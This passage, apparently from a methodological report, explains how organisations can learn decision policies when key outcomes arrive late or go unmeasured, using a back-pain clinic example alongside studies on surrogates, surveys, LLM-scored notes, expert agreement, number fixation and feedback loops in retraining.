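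Thumbtack's own data had a similar problem. The same-day signal that the company trained on was positively correlated with later purchases or bookings across users, but across five messages the rank correlation was about −0.8. Five messages are weak evidence, but in a later deployment, too, a one-day signal would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. The new policy had no measurable effect on the company's main business result, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too similar for most of the users who buy.

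The learnability check shows what a team loses by training only on a rare late outcome. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that favoured the same policy, one recorded for every case and the other for a tenth of them. Training on the whole log at once produced equally good policies with either reward, but in the step-by-step replay, the frequent reward was 50 percentage points ahead early on.

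### Combining a few late results with many early ones

If late results exist for some cases, analysts can use them to correct predictions based on early results. HyPeR, a method for doing this by Takehi and colleagues, trains on both kinds of results. Training only on cases with a known late result discards most of the log, and training only on early results can optimize for the wrong goal.

Takehi and colleagues apply it to the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust a policy. The same idea is easier to follow for a policy's value:

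V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) + (oᵢ / p(xᵢ)) · wᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) ]

Here rᵢ is the late outcome, sᵢ is the set of early results, and wᵢ is the propensity weight from the previous section. oᵢ is 1 if the late outcome is known and 0 if not, and p(xᵢ) is the probability that it is known. The formula starts with a prediction based only on the situation and the option, then updates it with the early results, which are available for every case. Finally, it corrects the updated prediction using the cases with a known late outcome, each of which also represents similar cases whose late outcome is unknown.

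Suppose the clinic telephones a random 20 of 100 injection patients after a year. With masking, the old rule based on the strength test predicts 4 points of function for each patient on average, but the 20 patients report an average of 1. Each of them stands for five patients, so the correction is

20 × 5 × (1 − 4) / 100 = −3

and the estimate falls from 4 to the true value of 1. The misleading test has done no lasting damage.

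If the test is informative, the clinic can estimate average function more precisely from the same number of calls. Suppose function has a standard deviation of 2 across all patients and 1.2 among patients with the same test result. The average from 20 calls alone has a standard error of 0.45. Combining the calls with test results for all 100 patients reduces this to 0.31, about what the clinic would get from 41 calls without the test.

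HyPeR needs full support, and it assumes that the chance of knowing the late outcome depends only on the situation, not on the option or the early result. A random telephone sample satisfies this assumption if people answer, but ordinary follow-up often doesn't because dropout is uneven. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows the chance to depend on the option and the early result as well. Its method still fails if patients with the same early results drop out because of how they feel later. Neither method helps if the clinic has no one-year results.

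Takehi and colleagues tested HyPeR on simulated data and on viewing records from a video platform where 1,411 users had watched all 3,317 videos. They used the share of each video that a user watched as the target outcome and hid it in 80% of cases. HyPeR produced better policies than training on the early signals or the target outcome alone. This is good evidence that HyPeR handles randomly missing data, but weaker evidence that it handles delay, because viewing time is not a late outcome and the researchers derived two of the four early signals directly from it.

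HyPeR can also include early outcomes as goals in their own right, with a chosen weight. In the experiments, training with a higher weight than this often produced a better policy, because early outcomes are more plentiful and less noisy. The researchers chose the training weight by scoring each candidate policy on separate data with the original weight. Without such a check, giving early outcomes extra weight could bring back the surrogate paradox.

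### Estimating a new policy's late outcome from old cases

Sometimes an organisation has plenty of late results, all from its old policy. Off-policy evaluation can use them, but late outcomes tend to be noisy, and large weights magnify the noise. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called LOPE, which reduces the noise by weighting each case according to its early result as well as correcting for the option chosen.

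It divides the expected late outcome into two parts:

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The surrogate effect, g, depends on the early results but not on the option that produced them. The action effect, h, is whatever the option adds to or subtracts from g. Surrogacy is the special case where h is always zero.

Suppose doctors gave 10% of patients exercise and the rest the injection, and the clinic wants to know how exercise for everyone would affect function. Ordinary weighting gives each exercise patient a weight of 10 and ignores everyone else. Now suppose 60% of exercise patients and 40% of injection patients pass a strength test. The overall pass rate was then 42%, and it would be 60% if everyone exercised. LOPE uses data from all the patients, giving each one who passed a weight of 60/42, or about 1.4, and each one who failed a weight of 40/58, or about 0.7.

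On their own, these weights would be misleading if the injection masks pain. LOPE therefore subtracts a predicted action effect from each late outcome before weighting it, then adds the action effect expected under the new policy:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ v(xᵢ, sᵢ) · (rᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + ĥ(xᵢ, π) ]

Here v is the weight based on early results. The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if ĥ correctly predicts the difference between options among people with the same early results, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall. With masking, the model would have to learn that injection patients have 3 points less function than exercise patients with the same test gain.

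In simulations where surrogacy failed moderately, LOPE's mean squared error was 71% lower than a surrogate-based method's when there were 1,000 cases, and 36% lower than the doubly robust estimator's when there were 200. Saito and colleagues then tested LOPE on three recommendation policies that a music streaming service had run for three weeks on about four million users. They estimated week-three streams from older data and from week-one clicks, streams, likes and dislikes. LOPE was the most accurate for all three policies. The doubly robust estimator's squared errors were 9–15% larger, and the surrogate-based method's were 11–19% larger. These are modest gains over a short horizon, and Saito and colleagues say that tests on longer-term outcomes would be valuable.

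LOPE also assumes that early results predict late outcomes in the same way in the old and new data. Seasonal changes in what people listen to could break this assumption. LOPE can't evaluate a treatment the clinic introduced last month, because no old case includes it.

### Weighing early benefits against late ones

Some early outcomes matter in themselves, not only as surrogates for later ones. Four weeks with less pain benefits a patient even if it has no effect on function, whereas a better score on a strength test matters only for what it predicts.

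Wu and colleagues train policies to maximise a weighted sum of the two kinds of benefit. If τₛ(x) is the effect of a treatment on the early outcome for patients like x, and τᵧ(x) is its effect on the late one, the best policy gives the treatment when

τₛ(x) + λ · τᵧ(x) ≥ 0

The weight λ is the value of a point of late benefit relative to a point of early benefit. Compared with the injection, exercise gives 2 points less pain relief and 2 points more function. If those were the only outcomes, exercise would be better for any λ above 1. An organisation can instead set a minimum for the early outcome and maximise the late one. This may suit job training, where participants often earn less at first and can afford to lose only so much income.

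The researchers tried this on data about 2,570 people from a study of job training, with simulated early and late outcomes. The table shows the total change in each outcome, compared with training nobody:

| Policy trained on | Change in early outcome | Change in late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early outcome only | +423 | −21 |
| Both, equally weighted | +383 | +70 |
| Late outcome only | +331 | +92 |

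The policy learned from early outcomes alone led to a slightly worse late outcome than training nobody. Giving half the weight to the late outcome achieved about three-quarters of the possible late benefit and lost about a tenth of the early benefit. The exact figures depend on how the researchers simulated the outcomes. Choosing the weighting, λ, requires a judgement about whose interests count and when, which can't be made from logged data alone.

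### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on which late results already exist. A new treatment has none, so a surrogate index may be the only way to estimate function in the first year. The clinic should treat that estimate as provisional, particularly if the treatment could affect the strength test in an unusual way. If outcomes arrive gradually, as recoveries and purchases do, a delay model needs fewer assumptions than a surrogate. LOPE suits a service that has long records of its old policy and wants to compare new ones before running them. Waiting for the late results is worthwhile when a wrong choice would be hard to reverse.

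For treatments it has used for more than a year, the clinic should probably start by phoning a random sample of past patients from each group. It could use their answers to check whether the strength test ranks the treatments correctly, and HyPeR could use them directly. If function has a standard deviation of 2 points, calling 20 patients per treatment would give a standard error of about 0.6 for the difference between two treatments. That is precise enough to detect a prediction that is wrong by 3 points, but not a difference of half a point between treatments.

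## Bringing qualitative outcomes into the decision

If the clinic counts both pain relief and function, its two treatments tie at 7 points each. The choice then depends on patients' confidence in managing pain, which is missing from the log. The clinic can try to measure confidence, or it can leave confidence unmeasured and change how it decides. Most organisations will need to do both, because measuring one qualitative outcome leaves others unmeasured.

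### Asking a random sample

The most direct way to measure confidence is to ask patients about it. Large online platforms do something similar. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven such platforms. Five were already using answers to questions about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time.

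If a platform chooses at random whom to survey and about what, enthusiasts have no more influence than anyone else, provided that people answer. With buttons that anyone can press at any time, a small fraction of users often produces most of the likes and comments, and on most platforms only a few per cent of users use controls such as "see less like this". People can also press buttons strategically to promote their own posts.

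Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had seen clear differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale with mostly positive labels, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which makes it easier to distinguish good videos from very good ones.

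Narrow questions work better than broad ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move measures such as general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.05, which is more than most clinics could recruit. The back-pain clinic would learn more by asking whether patients know what to do when their pain flares up than by asking about their quality of life.

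### People who do not reply

Suppose the clinic emails 100 exercise patients a question about confidence. Half of them have gained 4 points and half have gained nothing. Patients who now manage well have little reason to write back, so they reply less often:

| Gain in confidence | Patients | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 0 | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The average reply is 1, but the true average is 2. Sending the email to more patients would not help, because the reply rates would stay the same.

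If the clinic knew those rates, it could weight the replies as it weights treatments by their propensities. Each reply from the first group would count for five patients, and each reply from the second for 1.67:

(10 × 5 × 4 + 30 × 1.67 × 0) / 100 = 2

But the reply rate depends on the gain, which the clinic knows only for the people who replied. The clinic can estimate reply rates by age or initial severity, but if those traits are unrelated to the gain, the resulting weights will leave the average at 1.

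The clinic therefore has to reach some of the 60 patients who did not reply. Of these, 40 gained 4 points and 20 gained nothing, an average of 2.67. A nurse who telephones a random 15 of them should get an average close to that. Since 40% of all patients replied to the email and 60% did not, the combined estimate is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.67 = 2

with a standard error of about 0.25. If three of the 15 never pick up and the other 12 average 2.67, the clinic can fill in the missing three first with 0 and then with 4. The estimate then lies between about 1.7 and 2.2, so the three missing patients make little difference.

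### Predicting everyone's answer

Surveys cover only a small share of an advisor's recommendations, so platforms train a model on the answers to predict what other users would say about other items.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey-based model for short videos. Randomly chosen users rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Meta previously inferred interest from a set of rules, but users confirmed only 48.3% of the matches these rules identified. The survey model raised this to 63.2% and found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In experiments with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%.

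One platform at the workshop reported that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers. Such a model accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, so it is a poor guide to what one person thinks of one item. It can still help rank items. If an advisor picks the item with the highest prediction out of 100, the user's answer should be about half a standard deviation above average. This assumes that the correlation comes from differences between items. If the model mainly detects which users give high ratings to everything, it barely helps to choose between items for any one user. Thumbtack's notification signal had a similar fault. It separated buyers from non-buyers but ranked the messages badly.

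The model's inputs also limit what it can detect. Meta's survey model takes in the main ranking system's predictions of likes, shares and other actions, along with features of the content and the user. If a quality that people value is unrelated to all of these inputs, the model can't predict it, however many survey answers it trains on.

#### The "Retentive Relevance" question

Most surveys of this kind ask whether an item was good. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead asked users of a large social media platform, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. For comparison, they asked separate samples whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time. The questions appeared at random, including after videos the user had skipped.

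The team weighted the answers to match the wider user base on age, region, activity and time on the platform. Like the clinic's weights, these weights do not remove the bias if people's opinion of a video affected whether they answered.

The researchers then predicted whether each user would come back the next day. A model that used 28 days of past behaviour and other information was right 78% of the time, and adding the user's answer to the question about returning raised this to 83%. For users with little history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other two questions detectably improved accuracy.

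To use the question in ranking, the team trained a model to predict who would answer "likely" or "very likely". The platform promoted a video if the predicted probability was above 0.76 and demoted it if below 0.38. Videos in between kept their original score, which limits the damage from uncertain predictions. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. The drops in reported content (1.36%) and "not interested" feedback (2.6%) were clearer.

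Bakhshi and colleagues say that these results do not establish longer-run value to users. The question also measures something the platform wants. Like the owner of the smart pantry, a user may correctly expect to come back for more of something they would rather have less of. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines that value by people's deliberate, forward-looking aspirations. A team could get closer to this definition by asking users whether they want to spend more of their time this way, and could include both questions to find out where the answers differ.

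### Expert ratings and written notes

Users can say whether they enjoyed an article but often not whether it was accurate, so platforms use trained raters for qualities like accuracy. Google pays people to assess search results against written guidelines, and Facebook has had professional raters score posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain. Many workshop participants had found that items with higher predicted engagement had lower quality scores. Missing outcomes are most likely to change a recommendation when, as here, they tend to be worse for the items that score well on the logged outcomes.

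The clinic's physiotherapists' notes already contain expert opinions about patients' confidence. Reading them all would take too long, so the clinic could have a language model score each note from 0 to 4. But the model's mistakes may differ between treatments. Patients who have just had an injection often tell the physiotherapist that they feel great, and the model might score this as confidence in managing pain.

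Prediction-powered inference corrects for such mistakes with a small sample that people have scored by hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general version:

average = (λ / U) Σ g + (1 / L) Σ (Z − λ · g)

Z is the human score and g is the machine's. The first sum covers the U notes that only the machine has scored, and the second covers the L notes that have both scores. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the machine. With λ = 1, the estimate is the machine's average score plus the machine's average error in the hand-scored sample.

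Suppose a physiotherapist scores 50 randomly chosen notes from each treatment:

| | Injection | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's average, notes without a human score | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Machine's average, 50 checked notes | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Physiotherapist's average, same 50 notes | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Corrected average | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Exercise leads by 0.5 on the machine's averages alone and by 2 after the correction. The clinic has to correct each treatment separately. If it pooled the 100 checked notes, it would subtract the same 0.45 from both averages, and the gap would still be 0.5.

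The corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's scores are biased. The machine's accuracy affects only how much work it saves. If the clinic has many notes scored only by the machine and chooses the best λ, then L hand-scored notes give as precise an estimate as L / (1 − ρ²) would without the machine, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With ρ = 0.8, 50 hand-scored notes are equivalent to about 139. With ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to about 52. A survey model as weak as the one the platform reported would therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of an average, although it might still help with ranking. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares keeping the probability that a language model gives each label with keeping only the most likely label, and finds that this choice can also affect precision.

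Researchers have used corrections of this kind on other written records. *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) applies one, based on a small set of known causes of death, to causes that a model inferred from narrative accounts. *More power to you* (2023) compares the two arms of a randomised trial using machine scores for every text and human scores for some, which is close to what the clinic needs.

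*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) shows why the checking matters. It compared language models with experts who had coded the same interviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ChatGPT of the time averaged 0.41, and simpler models trained on the experts' codes averaged 0.54. Language models have improved greatly since then, but higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are equal for both treatments. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that human coders also make mistakes, particularly in large volumes of text. If the physiotherapist who checks the notes favors exercise, the correction will carry that bias into the estimate for all the patients.

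### Learning from cases where experts agree

Experts' past decisions may also contain information that the recorded outcome lacks. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere.

In most organisations only one expert decides each case, so nobody can measure agreement directly. The method estimates it in three steps:

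1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and pick out the cases where it predicts one decision with a probability above, say, 95%.
2. Estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Discard cases where the prediction depends on one or a few people, because the model may only have learned their habits.
3. In the remaining cases, replace the recorded outcome with the experts' decision. Train the advisor on the combined labels.

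The second step is needed because organisations rarely assign cases at random. If one worker covers every night shift, a model could predict decisions on night-time calls very accurately even though there is no evidence of what other workers would have decided. The method can also supply labels for cases that have none because of selective labelling, such as loan applicants whom every officer rejects.

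De-Arteaga and colleagues first tried combining recorded outcomes with expert decisions on emergency-department records, using simulated decisions by 20 experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. The experts recognised these additional patients well but judged many of the others badly. The team measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Models trained on admissions alone scored 0.80, those trained on the experts' decisions alone scored between 0.43 and 0.55, and those trained on the combined labels scored 0.86.

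They also applied it to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model already in use there predicted whether an investigation would lead the authorities to remove the child from home. Call workers look for any serious risk to a child, and many families need help without a removal. The researchers found cases that the workers consistently treated as high risk but a model trained on removals missed. The combined labels made the model significantly more precise on such cases.

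The method assumes that experts who agree are right, which the data cannot confirm. When all the simulated experts wrongly turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the combined labels still did slightly better than admissions alone, because the bias was not consistent enough to enter the labels. When every expert turned away every woman, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.602. One warning sign was a large change in the gap between the rates at which the model selected men and women, which was 0.59 in the failed case and 0.10 to 0.21 in the others. A large change can also be a real correction, so someone who knows the field has to interpret it.

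At the clinic, the weight of expert agreement depends on which outcomes the experts have seen. If all the doctors favour injections because they see patients only at four weeks, their agreement is based on the same narrow set of outcomes as the log. Physiotherapists who treat people for months have seen outcomes that are missing from the log, so their agreement is better evidence.

### Rules for outcomes that stay unmeasured

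Some outcomes will remain without a usable number, because measuring them costs too much or because nobody agrees on what to measure. An organisation can still let them affect the decision in several ways:

| Rule | What someone has to decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the outcome a weight | How much it is worth compared with recorded outcomes | A wrong weight can still produce the wrong choice |
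| Set a minimum standard | The lowest acceptable level | Gives no credit for doing better than the minimum |
| Let a reviewer block a policy | Who reviews, and on what grounds | Depends on the reviewer's judgement and independence |
| Revise the objective at intervals | How much may change between revisions | Harm can build up in the meantime |
| Present options without ranking them | Which facts to show, and how | Impractical for long lists |

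A weight has to multiply a score, so if the clinic has no confidence scores, the nearest equivalent is a fixed bonus for exercise. Any bonus above the break-even value decides the choice in advance. Platforms have plenty of scores but still find it hard to set weights. Their ranking formulas typically add up predicted actions, sometimes with hundreds of further adjustments. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that retain the most users, even though retention is easier to measure than what is good for users. Sometimes it is simpler to stop rewarding a suspect signal, as Facebook did in 2021 when it removed the weight that its ranking of political posts had given to predicted comments and shares.

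A minimum standard avoids the need for an exchange rate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser pushes every omitted attribute down to its floor, and a minimum standard raises that floor. Someone has to check that a policy meets the standard, but a yes-or-no check on a small sample is easier than scoring every case. But the rule can be too blunt. If the clinic required an average gain of 1 point in confidence, it would exclude the injection even for patients who would get 5 points more recorded benefit from it. The clinic could instead require that anyone who has an injection also gets a session on managing pain.

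A reviewer who can block a policy does not have to put a number on the problem. Managers can override a reviewer who lacks this power, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released a GPT-4o update that some of its testers thought felt slightly off. The reviewer can keep the old policy in place but cannot impose a new one, which is a useful limit. Because this power favours the status quo, it protects patients only if the existing policy is acceptable.

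Revising the objective suits outcomes that deteriorate gradually. In the earlier content recommender example, a team could have kept the gain in utility by revising the objective at the midpoint. The best time for a revision probably depends on how much the policy has changed, so a clinic might review its objective whenever the share of patients sent for injections has changed by ten percentage points, instead of once a year.

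A revision still requires someone to notice what has gone wrong. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, describe a system they worked on that emails each subscriber personalised news every day. They wanted to honour the topics that readers said they cared about, but few standard accuracy measures account for stated preferences. They relied largely on "taste-testing" the recommendations, and did not find this entirely satisfactory. Reading a sample of recommendations is quick and will reveal obvious faults, but it is unlikely to reveal a slow loss of readers' trust.

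#### When to leave options unranked

An advisor can also describe the options and let the person choose. At the clinic, a patient who values independence and one who needs to be back at work on Monday could reasonably choose differently from the same facts. Describing every option is practical with two treatments but not with thousands of songs, although a service can still avoid some comparisons by listing different kinds of items separately. Higley and colleagues note that newspapers put different kinds of news in separate sections, while research on recommenders has concentrated on a single ranked list.

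Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, offer a way to decide when a language model's preference between two options is firm enough to state. They repeat the question, then reword it or swap the order of the options, then add plausible details, and finally move to a broader or related situation. They treat the recommendation as unsupported if the preference changes in the first two tests, and as conditional on the added details if it changes only when they add them.

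They tried this with seven models on 100 choices across 22 topics. For every model, people asked independently tended to agree more with each other on choices where the model's recommendation had passed more of the tests, and the relation was statistically significant for six models. An advisor could use the test results to decide what to do next. For example, if its preference depends on whether the patient has a physically demanding job, it should ask about the job or present both treatments.

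A recommendation can pass the tests and still be wrong. An advisor that learned only from four-week pain scores might recommend the injection however the clinic phrased the question, because rephrasing doesn't supply the outcomes missing from its data.

### How people read a mixed scorecard

Several of these rules give the final decision to a person who sees some outcomes as numbers and others as descriptions, and that person may repeat the advisor's bias. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with over 23,000 participants, which found that people favour whichever option is better on the attribute shown as a number. The paper calls this quantification fixation.

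In a typical experiment, each of two options was better in one respect. The researchers chose at random which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words or as a picture. For example, everyone saw the same two hotels, one cheaper and one with a higher rating. Some people saw prices in dollars and ratings as rows of stars. Others saw numerical ratings and prices as rows of cash symbols. The table shows how often people chose one of the options in each version:

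| Option | Chosen when its advantage was the number | Chosen when the other attribute was the number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the higher rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the higher management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference location with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with the higher maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the higher accountability score, in-person sample | 56.7% | 41.4% |
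| The same charity, US representative sample | 56.0% | 25.9% |

These effects range from small to moderately large by the usual standards. They appeared even when people could convert the words into numbers. In the conference experiment, for example, participants could see that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. The last three rows involved real money. Participants who hired a worker earned a bonus that depended on the worker's quiz score, which maths scores predicted better than the other score on display. They earned 6% less when the other score was the one shown as a number.

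Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how easily people can compare numbers. In one experiment, participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial and the other more efficient. When scores were easy to compare, such as 75/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan if benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% did if efficiency was. When the same scores were written in a harder form, such as 51/68, those shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the fixation on numbers disappeared. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, but measured skill with numbers made no detectable difference. A manager who likes data may therefore need more protection from this bias than one who does not.

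The researchers also tested whether people take a number as a sign that an attribute is important, and found no evidence that they do. Most participants made a single quick choice online, so the effect could be smaller among doctors or product teams who know the subject well. It could also be larger on real scorecards, which often give a precise figure for clicks and only a vague sentence about trust.

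In the employee experiment, choices shifted only when one attribute was a number and the other was in words. When both were numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests the clinic could avoid the shift by describing every outcome in the same terms, for example "injection somewhat better" for pain relief and "exercise somewhat better" for function and confidence. Inventing a precise figure for confidence would also make the formats match, but would hide how uncertain that outcome is. Reviewers can also write down their view of the unmeasured outcomes before they see the metrics, as they can with break-even ranges.

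### Noise, prejudice and gaming

There are serious arguments against giving human judgement more influence. Experts often disagree, and in the New York bail study a model predicted missed court dates better than judges did. A team could also cite "qualitative benefits" to defend almost any decision.

Averaging several opinions reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not of a shared bias. Suppose each physiotherapist estimates how far exercise leads in confidence, and the estimates vary around the true value of 2 with a standard deviation of 3. One opinion is then of little use, but the average of nine independent opinions has a standard error of 1. If all nine share a prejudice that lowers their estimates by 2 points, their average will be close to zero, and asking more physiotherapists with the same prejudice will make the clinic more certain of that wrong estimate.

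Models trained on past judgements can reproduce such prejudices. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took the admission scores of 1,112 applicants to a master's programme, which run from 4 to 20, and deliberately raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They removed the gender field and trained a model on a standard numerical summary of each applicant's documents, but the summary still revealed gender almost perfectly. At the largest bias, hardly any women remained in the model's top fifth.

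The researchers then had language models score each application on hundreds of expert-defined criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and trained a model on those scores instead. This reduced the disparities and selected better applicants, as measured by the original scores. Detailed criteria therefore offer some protection, because a model trained on them has less irrelevant information to learn a prejudice from. They don't help if the criteria are prejudiced. A clinic that defined confidence as speaking fluently about one's condition would underrate the confidence of patients who are less at ease in the language.

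These objections are good reasons to structure judgement and check it, but not to leave out the unmeasured outcomes. Omitting confidence from an advisor is also a judgement, because it gives confidence a weight of zero without anyone having to defend that weight.

Both users and platforms can manipulate new metrics. Cunningham and colleagues say that users sometimes block or report posts to push them down for everyone else, and that platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or scoring each user's trustworthiness. Random surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate, but the platform chooses the question. The workshop's summary acknowledges that a team can try different wordings until an innocuous question supports a change it already wanted to make.

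The same could happen at the clinic. If physiotherapists know that a language model scores their notes for confidence, they may start to write "confident" more often. A colleague who checks the notes would see the same word and reach the same score. To catch this, the clinic could telephone a few patients each month, ask how they would handle a flare-up, and keep the answers out of the advisor's training and the staff's targets. If the scores from the notes rise while these answers stay the same, the clinic should stop training on the notes until it knows why.

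## What repeated retraining does to neglected options

Weighting, late results and telephone samples can all correct the clinic's estimate of how well exercise works, but only if some patients still receive it as a treatment. In a feedback loop, where an advisor learns from the results of its own recommendations, the number of patients who receive exercise can fall with every retraining.

### Four rounds at the clinic

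Suppose the clinic logs only pain relief at four weeks. It treats 1,000 patients every three months and then retrains its advisor. To avoid sudden changes, the clinic has each retraining halve the share of patients who get the treatment with the lower recorded average. It also phones a random 20% of patients after a year to ask about function, but does not use the answers in training. Both outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.

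| Round | Exercise patients per 1,000 | Standard error of their average pain relief | Exercise patients with one-year results | Average recorded outcome, all patients | Average total benefit, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.17 | 60 | 5.40 | 7.60 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.24 | 30 | 5.70 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 75 | 0.35 | 15 | 5.85 | 7.15 |
| 4 | 38 | 0.49 | 8 | 5.92 | 7.08 |

A manager who looks only at the log sees steady improvement, while patients' average total benefit falls. The advisor's error is the same size in every round, because exercise always has 4 more points of unrecorded benefit than the injection. But the error affects more patients with each round, and the evidence that could correct it disappears.

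The standard error of exercise's pain score doubles between the first and third rounds, because only a quarter as many patients get exercise. The score is still precise enough to measure a gap of 2 points. The loss of precision matters more for one-year function, where exercise's true lead is also 2 points. In the first round, this lead is more than four times the standard error of the difference. By the fourth round, it is less than twice the standard error, so an ordinary significance test would often miss it.

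The late results also arrive after most of the damage is done. By the time the first patients reach one year, the clinic has retrained four times and sends only about 19 in 1,000 patients to exercise. The 60 results from that first group are the best evidence about exercise that any round will produce.

Keeping old records helps with precision, since the four rounds together contain 563 exercise patients, but their pain scores repeat the same error.

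### Bad luck that lasts

The clinic neglects exercise because of missing outcomes, but an option can also be neglected because its first few results were unlucky. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses this "hot stove effect". People and algorithms try an option more often after good results, so they soon find out if they have overrated it. They try it less often after bad results, so an underrated option stays underrated for longer.

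In Denrell's example, a learner tries an option twice. If the average result is above the option's true value, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The first two results therefore make up a sixth of the data after a good start and two-thirds after a bad one. If results have a standard deviation of 3, the final average is expected to be 0.42 points too low, and about 59% of learners underestimate the option.

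The bias fades as data accumulate. If the clinic gave exercise to 300 patients and then to another 150 or 75, depending on the results, Denrell's formula gives an error of less than 0.01 points. Luck therefore matters most for services with thousands of rarely tried items, and for outcomes that arrive late and leave few results to learn from. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar negative bias for many standard algorithms that learn while they choose. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that the bias can be positive if analysts also use the data to decide when to stop or which option to report. The winner's average may then be too high while the neglected options' averages are too low.

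A formula in *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which is about a system that repeatedly tries to improve its own video-understanding software, gives the chance of losing a good option after one trial:

P(lost) = Φ((ω − Δ) / σ) · (1 − ρ)

Δ is the option's true lead, ω is how much the trial understates that lead on average, σ is the noise in the trial, ρ is the chance of reconsidering a rejected option, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the paper's values for its own system, including ρ = 7.6%, the formula gives a 54% chance of losing an improvement.

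If an option's true lead, Δ, is larger than ω, the amount by which the scores understate it, a bigger trial makes the loss less likely. At the clinic, exercise's true lead is 2, but pain scores understate it by 4, so a bigger trial makes the loss more likely. Raising ρ gives exercise another chance, but a second trial that measures only pain will probably lead to the same rejection.

### Stable policies and best policies

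Predictions can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model θ. Repeated retraining means choosing, in each round, the model with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced.

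A model is stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. The best model is the one with the lowest error on the data it produces itself:

- stable: θ = the model with the lowest error on D(θ)
- best: θ = the model for which error on D(θ) is lowest

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.7 produces heads 75% of the time, so retraining raises the forecast to 0.75, then to 0.7625, and eventually to about 0.767, where it stays. The average squared error there is 0.179. A forecast of 0.9 would produce heads 80% of the time and lower the error to 0.170, because it makes the coin more predictable. But retraining would lower that forecast to 0.8 and eventually back to about 0.767.

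Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly curved and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to the best ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that, in general, being stable and being the best do not imply each other. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from the best.

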